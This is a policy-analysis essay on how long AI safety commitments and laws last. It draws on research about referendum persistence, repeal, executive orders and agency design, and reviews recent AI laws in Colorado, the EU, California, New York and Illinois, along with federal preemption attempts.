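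The figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The pretraining delay has little effect in Lifland's model because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The waiting period has a larger effect because it would apply to every new AI model, but researchers can use the previous one, which is only slightly worse, in the meantime. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

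In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that reaching a critical level might take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when American companies are so close together. Investors did not seem worried about the cost, since ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

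The delays are also easy to reverse. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include it because that version dates from July. The company could end the wait without revising any published framework. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalize its steps over time. If the company writes the wait into its policy, outsiders will at least be able to see when the wait changes.

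## How long laws survive once passed

A company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, but changing a law takes a legislature, a court or a popular vote. Laws should therefore last longer, and most do. The effect of passing a law is harder to estimate, because some laws would have passed later anyway.

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents, and the rule is still in force 20 years later. If the state would have adopted the same rule five years later anyway, the original vote made a difference for only five years. *Raw survival* is the chance that a law is still in force after a given time. *Counterfactual persistence* subtracts the chance that the same policy would be in force if the law had failed:

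counterfactual persistence = P(in force at time t, if passed) − P(in force at time t, if failed)

Counterfactual persistence is how much passing a law raises the chance that its policy will be in force years later. If a policy has a 95 percent chance of being in force after 20 years with the law and a 90 percent chance without it, the law's counterfactual persistence is 5 percentage points. If the chances are 50 percent with the law and 5 percent without it, the figure is 45 points.

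The second probability is harder to estimate, because nobody can see the same proposal both pass and fail. Proposals that passed were usually more popular than those that failed, so comparing all the proposals in the two groups doesn't solve the problem.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this in a dissertation supported by Stanford IRISS, a social science institute. He collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50 percent. A measure that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5 percent, and small events could have changed either result, but only the first becomes law.

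Freitas-Groff then traced each policy's legal history to see whether it, or a version of it, was in force in later years. For policies of a given age, say 40 years, a regression discontinuity design estimates how the chance of being in force changes with the vote share, separately for policies that passed and policies that failed. It extends both estimates to the passing threshold and measures the gap between them. Public support doesn't jump at that threshold, so any gap should come from passage itself.

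Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law within a few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing.

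How long a policy stays in force is very different from how long its passage affects whether it is in force. If 80 percent of policies remain after 100 years, a constant rate of loss would be about 0.2 percent a year, which gives a half-life of roughly 300 years. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect of passage at about 50 years. About half of the passed policies still in force after a century would probably have been in force even if they had not passed when they did.

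### How many extra years a vote buys

The effect of passing a law fades more slowly over time. If it falls from 100 points to 50 in the first 50 years and to 40 by year 100, its average rate of decline drops from 1.4 percent a year to about 0.4 percent.

Adding up the gap over time gives the expected number of extra years in force. With these round numbers, passage adds about 58 years in the first century. If the slow later rate continued forever, passage would add about 90 more after that, for a total of nearly 150. Freitas-Groff's own estimate is at least 100 years. The 58-year figure is much more reliable than the total of nearly 150, because most of that total comes from years that nobody has observed.

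Charities that fund policy campaigns have often assumed that a win keeps a policy in place for about five extra years. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times as high. One objection is that analysts may choose a short period on purpose, to allow for laws that stay in force but stop mattering. He accepts that this could justify using 50 to 100 years, but not 5 to 10.

The 40-point gap also understates what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have taken up the issue, because the losing group includes policies whose supporters tried again and won. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes to preserve land. They found that places where a measure barely failed held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. When Freitas-Groff adjusted for repeat attempts, assuming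 that a win has the same effect on the first try as on any later one, the estimated effect of a successful campaign rose to about 60 points. So if 80 percent of winning policies last, only about 20 percent of losing ones would be in force without another campaign.

### Congress, state legislatures and other countries

Referendums are an unusual way to make law, so Freitas-Groff also looked at bills in Congress, referendums in other countries and existing data on state legislation. The state data let him compare states that had adopted a policy with similar states that had not. The pattern was similar in all three settings, but the samples for Congress and foreign referendums were much smaller and covered shorter periods.

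Congress differed in that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. Taxes showed a similar pattern. Legislators can compromise more easily on the size of a tax increase than on a yes-or-no question. This matters for AI because, when a policy is easy to adjust, an early win may have little lasting effect on whether *some* version of it exists, though it may still affect how strong that version is.

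### Why the effect lasts, and when it is weaker

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest later returns to normal. Opponents of a law that narrowly passed then turn their attention elsewhere, as do supporters of one that narrowly failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies created their own support.

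If this is right, the effect of passage should be weaker for policies that people go on caring about. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had more news coverage before the election season, did show somewhat less persistence. The size of a policy's likely impact made no difference, whether he judged it himself or used official forecasts of its cost. The policy's topic and political leaning made little difference either.

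These checks help rule out the possibility that laws survive only because they are trivial. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislatures often repeal such policies.

Broad support may also weaken counterfactual persistence, since a popular policy that fails is likely to pass later. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, passing a measure had about a quarter less effect 100 years later if it had more than 55 percent support. Results from real votes in states that require a supermajority were similar to those in the main study, but there were too few cases to detect a difference of that size. A popular law can therefore be very safe from repeal even if the vote that passed it made only a modest difference.

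### Repeal and amendment in Congress

Congress rarely repeals a major law. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, no government publication lists major repeals, so Ragusa and Birkhead searched newspapers and historical reference works. Calculating the chance that a major law is repealed in a given year would also require the number of major laws in force each year.

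Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) report, in a summary of their work, that repeals spike when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in the 1994 elections. Such a party has a backlog of laws it dislikes and enough discipline to repeal them.

But a party can want repeal for years and still fail. The Republicans won control of Congress and the White House for 2017 after six years of promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and more than fifty symbolic votes against it. *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead's book on repeals, recounts how the party then failed to repeal most of the law. Late that year Republicans did reduce the penalty for going without insurance to zero, but the requirement to have insurance stayed in the law.

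*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) compares the fight over the Affordable Care Act with two earlier repeal drives. The campaign against Prohibition won in 1933, nearly 14 years after the ban on alcohol took effect. The campaign against Section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act, which lets states forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union, failed in the 1960s, and the section is still law. These are three of the most famous repeal drives in American history. Only the one against Prohibition achieved outright repeal, and most laws never face a comparable drive.

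Amendment is more common than repeal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examined how long significant federal laws keep their original terms. Congress was more likely to amend laws passed when different parties controlled the branches of government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the likelihood of amendment.

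This result conflicts with the common advice to seek the broadest possible coalition. A united majority can write a law that protects its preferred policy against later changes, while a diverse coalition may have to leave difficult points vague or accept terms that some members hope to reopen. However, the evidence concerns divided control of government, which differs from support from both parties because a law passed under one party's control can still attract many votes from the other.

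Laws passed under divided government seem more likely to need amending, but divided government after enactment seems to offer protection. Lewis found that American agencies were safer while control was divided, because their opponents could not act alone.

In a report on a follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan point out that expectations about a law's future affect compliance. A company that expects Congress to rescind or revise a law has less reason to spend money to comply with it. Companies that have not yet spent anything gain the most from repeal, so a widespread belief that a law won't last can help to end it.

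### How programmes change and die

Congress can also end or shrink a programme without repealing the law that created it. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and recorded when programmes ended separately from when they were restructured. Both were common, and funding often changed substantially. Programmes were at greatest risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

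Programmes less than ten years old were especially vulnerable after Congress changed hands, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, describing the study to the Niskanen Center, said a programme in its first decade has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of dying or changing form. At 4.5 percent a year, 37 percent of programmes would do so within ten years.

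The annual rate of 4 to 5 percent is about 20 times the 0.2 percent implied by the survival of narrowly passed referendum policies. The two figures cover different populations and use different definitions. Freitas-Groff counted a referendum policy as in force if a version of it remained, while the 4 to 5 percent includes programmes that Congress restructured.

### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examined why some American reforms lasted after enactment and others did not. He argued that a lasting reform changes who has power and what people have invested in. If the old interest groups and institutions remain as they were, they can slowly win back what they lost.

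Airline deregulation is his clearest success. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then ended those controls. New airlines entered the market, and the old ones reorganized their routes around large hubs. Within a few years, many companies would have lost money if the controls had returned, and Congress had closed the board that ran them.

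Congress soon undid part of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which had cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and closed many tax breaks to pay for the cut. Lobbyists still wanted tax breaks, congressional committees could still grant them, and few businesses depended on a simple tax code. By 1993 Congress had raised the top rate to 39.6 percent and begun adding new breaks.

A law can spend a lot of money without creating loyal supporters. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy, and in 2025 a new majority ended many of them early. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) found that people living closer to new plants were more likely to notice them but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. They mostly credited state governors. This shows that benefits which are hard to trace to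 a law may not create much support for it. The subsidies may still have had defenders, since a person can value a local factory without knowing which president paid for it.

Patashnik's account can be reconciled with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies do not generally create their own support if the two describe different kinds of law. Most laws drop out of public attention and then need few defenders because nobody is attacking them. A law that still has determined opponents needs defenders who would lose something if it ended, and the health law had millions of them by 2017. Patashnik's evidence comes from a handful of prominent reforms, so it applies more to contested laws than to the ordinary ones that make up most of Freitas-Groff's sample.

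### Executive orders

A US president can revoke any earlier president's executive order by signing a new one, but most orders outlast a change of party. Presidents have revoked only about 25 percent of all executive orders, and the number on the books has grown steadily since the middle of the twentieth century. This suggests that ease of repeal is not the main thing that determines whether an order survives.

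Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She explains how long an order lasts partly by features fixed when the president signs it and partly by political conditions that change later. Few others have studied the question, and Thrower notes on the regulation blog Notice & Comment that a recent book on executive orders cites her article as one of the only analyses of how long they last.

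New presidents have typically revoked only a small share of their predecessor's orders on arrival:

| New president | Year | Predecessor's orders revoked | Amended | Share of predecessor's orders revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 2001 | 25 of 364 | 8 | 7% |
| Barack Obama | 2009 | 9 of 291 | 4 | 3% |
| Donald Trump | 2017 | 11 of 276 | 2 | 4% |

The long-run figures are hard to interpret because many of the orders, both revoked and unrevoked, were trivial or finished. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once that the White House called obsolete or inactive. They make up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Without these revocations, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about 25 to 19 percent, and Thrower's main results are also weaker when she leaves them out. Many of the 75 percent that no president has revoked may also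 have no remaining effect.

Presidents have also become more aggressive in revoking their predecessors' orders. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's executive orders and memoranda, including his main order on AI. Biden had signed 162 executive orders, and Trump revoked more than a third of them that day. The older revocation rates of 3 to 7 percent are a poor guide to what happens now when a new president strongly opposes the last one's programme. They were never a good guide for prominent orders, which a successor is much more likely to notice than routine ones.

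An executive order can still have lasting effects if it strengthens the groups that benefit from it before the next president takes office. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a sympathetic president acts alone to help a group too weak to win in Congress. The group grows stronger as a result, and later politicians become less willing to oppose it. If the model is right, an executive order on AI testing would be more likely to have lasting effects if it created a profitable testing industry within four years. The model shows that this can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it does.

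### Whether referendums are a fair comparison for AI rules

The referendum evidence is the best available on how long policy stays different because a law passed rather than failed, but a law on AI testing differs from a typical ballot measure in several ways.

Ballot measures that amend a state constitution are better protected than ordinary statutes, because a legislature can't simply vote to remove them. Twenty-four states let citizens propose statutes or constitutional amendments, according to *Expanding Citizen Led Policymaking in the Twenty First Century* (2025). Oregon voters have often used initiatives to change their constitution, a scholar told Sweet Home News in *Oregon voters reject most laws in referendums*. This protection probably doesn't affect the comparison with ordinary laws much, because Freitas-Groff found similar persistence for ordinary legislation and little difference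 between states with different ballot rules.

A bigger concern is that his explanation depends on attention falling after the vote, but AI is likely to become more important to voters and companies as it becomes more capable. A few very large developers also have a permanent stake in any law that regulates them, and they can pay people to work on it every year. Both differences suggest that people will try to change AI laws more often than the average referendum policy. Supporters of failed AI laws will probably keep trying too, which would lower counterfactual persistence even if the laws that pass survive.

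Many details of AI rules are also negotiable. A legislature can raise the amount of computing power at which a duty begins, narrow the definition of a serious accident, lengthen a reporting deadline or postpone the start date. Freitas-Groff's results for Congress and taxes are therefore more relevant than his headline figure. They suggest that an early win will have more effect on what an AI law requires than on whether a state or country eventually has one.

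Technical rules can also lose their effect while remaining in force. In 1990 Congress created a national market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Permits cost more than $1,000 a tonne at their peak in 2005, and power companies invested heavily to avoid needing them. Court decisions and newer regulations then made the national permits largely unnecessary, and by 2012 they were almost worthless, although the law was still in force. Freitas-Groff suggests that changes in technology may limit a policy's impact more than politics does. An AI law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute could become irrelevant in a few years if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less.

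## AI laws and orders: repeal, replacement and postponement

Most repeals, replacements and postponements of AI laws so far have come after the laws passed but before companies had to comply. Colorado repealed its main AI law before it applied, and the European Union postponed the largest part of its AI Act. The main American executive order on AI is an exception, because Donald Trump revoked it after more than a year in effect.

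### Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so it lasted 448 days. Its main requirement for AI companies was that any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence.

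In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made this a quarterly reporting requirement. Once the regulation was final, a new administration would have needed a slower public procedure to withdraw it. The department never finished it, so the reporting duty ended with the order.

Revoking an order doesn't cancel what agencies have already done under it. Three days later Trump signed a second order that told agencies to review those actions and undo any that conflicted with his policy. Several products of Biden's order survived in some form:

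- The US AI Safety Institute stayed open, with a new name and a partly new mandate.
- NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI stayed in use, although in 2025 the administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework behind it.
- The White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI in April 2025. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, publish a list of their AI systems and test the riskiest ones before use.

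The 10²⁶ figure is also still in use. California, New York and Illinois all use it to define the models their laws cover, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Most of what survived was advice or internal government procedure, which requires very little of AI companies. The reporting duty, the part companies had to obey, did not survive. In June 2026, a new executive order created a similar but voluntary process for some developers to share models with the government before release.

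### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered businesses that used AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Industry and some Democrats, including Governor Jared Polis, disliked it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In August 2025 legislators met in a special session to rewrite the law, failed to agree, and postponed it to 30 June 2026.

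On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. In its own complaint, the department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate by race and sex to avoid discriminatory results (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*).

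On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced Colorado's 2024 law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the suits when he signed it. LawFuel mentions a federal injunction, but a temporary order of that kind would have left the constitutional questions open. The 2024 law had been enacted 727 days earlier and had never applied.

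| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | Dropped |
| Tell people that AI is involved in a decision | Yes | Kept |
| Explain an adverse decision, and offer correction and human review | Yes | Kept |
| Developers document uses, training data and limitations | Yes | Kept |

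Colorado's new AI law covers more tools than the 2024 law it replaces. The 2024 law applied to "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in a decision. The new one applies to any technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person sign off on the decision. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) therefore describes the change as a refinement, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

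Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for safety. Someone rejected for a loan with the help of an AI tool can still get an explanation and ask for human review, but the new law does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the tool treats people fairly. The 2024 law ended under the strictest definition and lost about half of its duties under a looser one.

xAI's lawsuit, filed five weeks before the repeal, and the approaching deadline probably affected when legislators changed the law more than whether they did. The legislature had already tried to rewrite it in 2025, and the governor had wanted changes from the start. The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. PYMNTS expected the state attorney general to issue further guidance for particular sectors before then, so some of the detail depends on officials rather than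 on the text legislators approved.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, and the first two started on time. Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, followed in August 2025.

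The third and largest stage covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone it by approving the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). The law moved the duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products as a safety component from August 2027 to August 2028.

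The main argument for delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show they complied. The European Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. That makes planning easier, but the duties could start before the standards are finished, which would give companies the same argument for a further delay.

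Besides postponing rules, the omnibus added a ninth ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026. The omnibus also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the package as a way to support companies and prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions.

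Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that companies will face nearly the same demands when the new date arrives. Supporters of the Act can also object to the delay, because it makes job applicants and borrowers wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

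If missing standards were the only problem, the postponement could fix it by allowing more time. If the duties themselves are too expensive, the postponement only delays the problem, because companies will have as much reason to lobby in 2027 as they had in 2025, and they now know that the deadline can be changed.

Postponement can also permanently reduce what the law covers. A high-risk system that is on the market before the start date generally has to comply only if its developer later changes its design significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. Every month of delay therefore lets more systems reach the market before the rules apply, and some of them may stay in use for years.

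### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws that deal most directly with AI safety cover "frontier" models, the most capable ones. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, as planned. Two later laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, contain similar duties.

SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. A developer with a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do to prevent one. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

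California lets each company decide how strict its framework is. A company that promises to halt training after a bad test result must do so, which exposes it to much more legal risk than a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures". This gives a careful company a reason to promise less. A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This should make silent revisions riskier, but a company can still openly weaken a promise.

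Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. In February 2026 it removed the last of its unconditional pause promises by revising the voluntary policy.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording did not require them for that model. Before SB 53 this would have been an argument about the company's good faith, but now an attorney general could take it to court. The publicity and legal discovery would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million penalty, which is small for a company of its size.

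New York removed more from its AI law before it was due to take effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. They removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

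Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring the largest developers to hire independent auditors.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $3 million, for repeat violations | $3 million, for repeat violations |
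| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Filings on who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |

The later laws kept California's basic design and added to it, which is some evidence that California's law influenced them. The shared design also lets opponents attack them all with a single federal law.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order can't do this by itself, so a president who wants to get rid of state AI laws needs Congress or the courts to overturn them. Neither had done so by early December 2026.

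| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on most state AI rules, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Similar clause in the yearly defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | In effect, but no state law struck down |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft with a three-year override | Sponsors followed it with narrower bills |
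| July 2026 | FTC statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Never reached the House floor |

The 2025 attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House supported them. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the clause (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted the clause's failure as the White House's second major defeat of the year on the issue.

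Trump then tried to act alone through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Colorado's was the only law it named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to that law in April 2026, which appears to have been the first action of its kind under the order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*).

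The order has not stopped states from legislating. By June 2026, they were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Courts have not been especially receptive to such challenges either. When xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, the trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed.

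The June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have created federal duties much like California's and added licensed outside auditors. Preemption usually doesn't repeal a state law, so California could probably have enforced SB 53 again after the block ended, unless Congress had renewed it.

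People disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not affect the state frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expected those laws to be affected most. This fits the text better, because the draft barred states from "continuing in effect, or enforcing" rules on model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but "net-negative as written" because it overrode too much state law.

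The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the Act would also block duties that states have already imposed.

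A federal law that overrides state AI laws could be stricter than they are. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. None of the three state laws includes such a power. If Congress passed the bill, a survival table would show SB 53 losing much of its force, even though frontier developers would face more regulation than before. But the protection would depend on one federal official, who might not want to use the power, and states would be less able to intervene.

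*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Such a law would be much less of a threat to SB 53, though somebody would have to decide what counts as stricter.

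### Whether laws are weakest before they start

The table gives the dates for each set of rules.

| Rules | Signed or in force | Planned start | Actual start | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | At once | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | May 2024 | February 2026 | Never | Repealed May 2026 |
| Colorado, 2026 law | May 2026 | January 2027 | – | Waiting |
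| EU bans | August 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Applied, with one added |
| EU general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Applied |
| EU standalone high-risk systems | August 2024 | August 2026 | – | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU high-risk AI in products | August 2024 | August 2027 | – | Postponed to August 2028 |
| California, training data | September 2024 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Applied, under appeal |
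| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Applied |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 90 days after signing | – | Amended, due January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 | Unclear | – | Too new to judge |

A law is likely to be most vulnerable to repeal, replacement or postponement before it takes effect. Companies haven't yet spent money on complying, and few people would miss the law because nobody has benefited from it yet. Delay is also an easy compromise for legislators, since it doesn't take away anything people already have.

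The dates fit this idea. By 5 December 2026, these rules had together spent about 8.9 years waiting to apply and 5.0 years in application. This count leaves out the executive order and Illinois, and treats the EU's two groups of high-risk duties as one because the same law moved both. Four setbacks came while rules were waiting to apply, a rate of 45 percent a year: Colorado's delay, Colorado's repeal, the EU's postponement and New York's amendments. None came after a rule began to apply.

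Four events are too few to establish that the risk is higher in the waiting period. If the risk were the same in both periods, there would still be a 17 percent chance of all four falling in the waiting period, because the rules spent 64 percent of their time in it. New York's case is also debatable, since legislators had agreed to the changes before the governor signed. Without it, the chance rises to 26 percent.

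The type of duty may matter more than the timing. The rules in Colorado and the EU's high-risk category cover thousands of ordinary businesses, including many that did not see themselves as AI companies. SB 53 covers a handful of developers, most of which were already publishing safety frameworks. Legislators also tend to allow more time before expensive duties take effect, and those duties attract more opposition. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are a counterexample, because they started on schedule despite a full year's wait and heavy lobbying.

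A law can also start on time without being enforced. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 as planned, but the government had promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

The executive order is an exception to this pattern. It applied from the day Biden signed it, yet one signature was enough to end it. A federal override could also end several state laws that already apply, all at once, so a single vote in Congress could raise the second period's figure above zero.

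## Which design features lengthen life

The politicians or founders who set up an institution decide its legal form, who appoints its leaders, who pays for it and whether it has an end date. Researchers have compared how long institutions with different designs last. These comparisons can show which features are associated with a longer life, but it is much harder to show that the features cause it.

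### Insulation from the president

Members of Congress who distrust a future president can place an agency partly outside the president's control. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether this lengthens an agency's life. His data, nearly the same as in his earlier study, covered 416 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 ended. As before, agencies created by statute lasted longer than others. The table gives his results for other features.

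| Feature | Hazard, relative to agencies without it | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.63 times | 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on appointees from one party | 0.46 times | More than doubled |
| Budget bypasses normal White House review | 0.30 times | About 60%, against 20% |
| Run by a board or commission | 2.0 times | About a third as high |

A board on its own seems to shorten an agency's life. Lewis suggests that boards make easy targets because they have a reputation for being slow and bad at planning. By his estimates, an agency with a board lasts half as long as a similar agency with a single head. If the board's members have fixed terms, it lasts about 77 percent as long, and if the board must also be balanced by party, about 2.5 times as long. A legislature that created an AI commission without party balance might therefore get a body that ends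 sooner than one with a single head.

The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain, with a 95 percent interval that runs from a life 20 percent shorter to one nearly three times as long. Fixed terms may also protect agencies from presidential control less than they appear to. According to research Lewis cites, presidents typically needed only about two years to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board by choosing its members. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed members of several commissions before their terms ended, so the protection may be weaker now than in the period Lewis studied.

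Lewis thinks insulated agencies last longer because they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them. The typical member of Congress changes views slowly, while a new president can pull an ordinary agency sharply in one direction. Insulation could instead work by making an agency harder to abolish. But fixed terms and party balance do little to make abolition legally harder, so their link with long life supports Lewis's account, although only 23 agencies had party balance.

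If Lewis is right, an agency insulated from the president still depends on Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972, was established by statute. Its board was split evenly between the parties, its director had a six-year term, and the White House did not control its budget. A new majority in Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and it closed. Its work was closer to an AI safety institute's than that of most agencies in Lewis's data.

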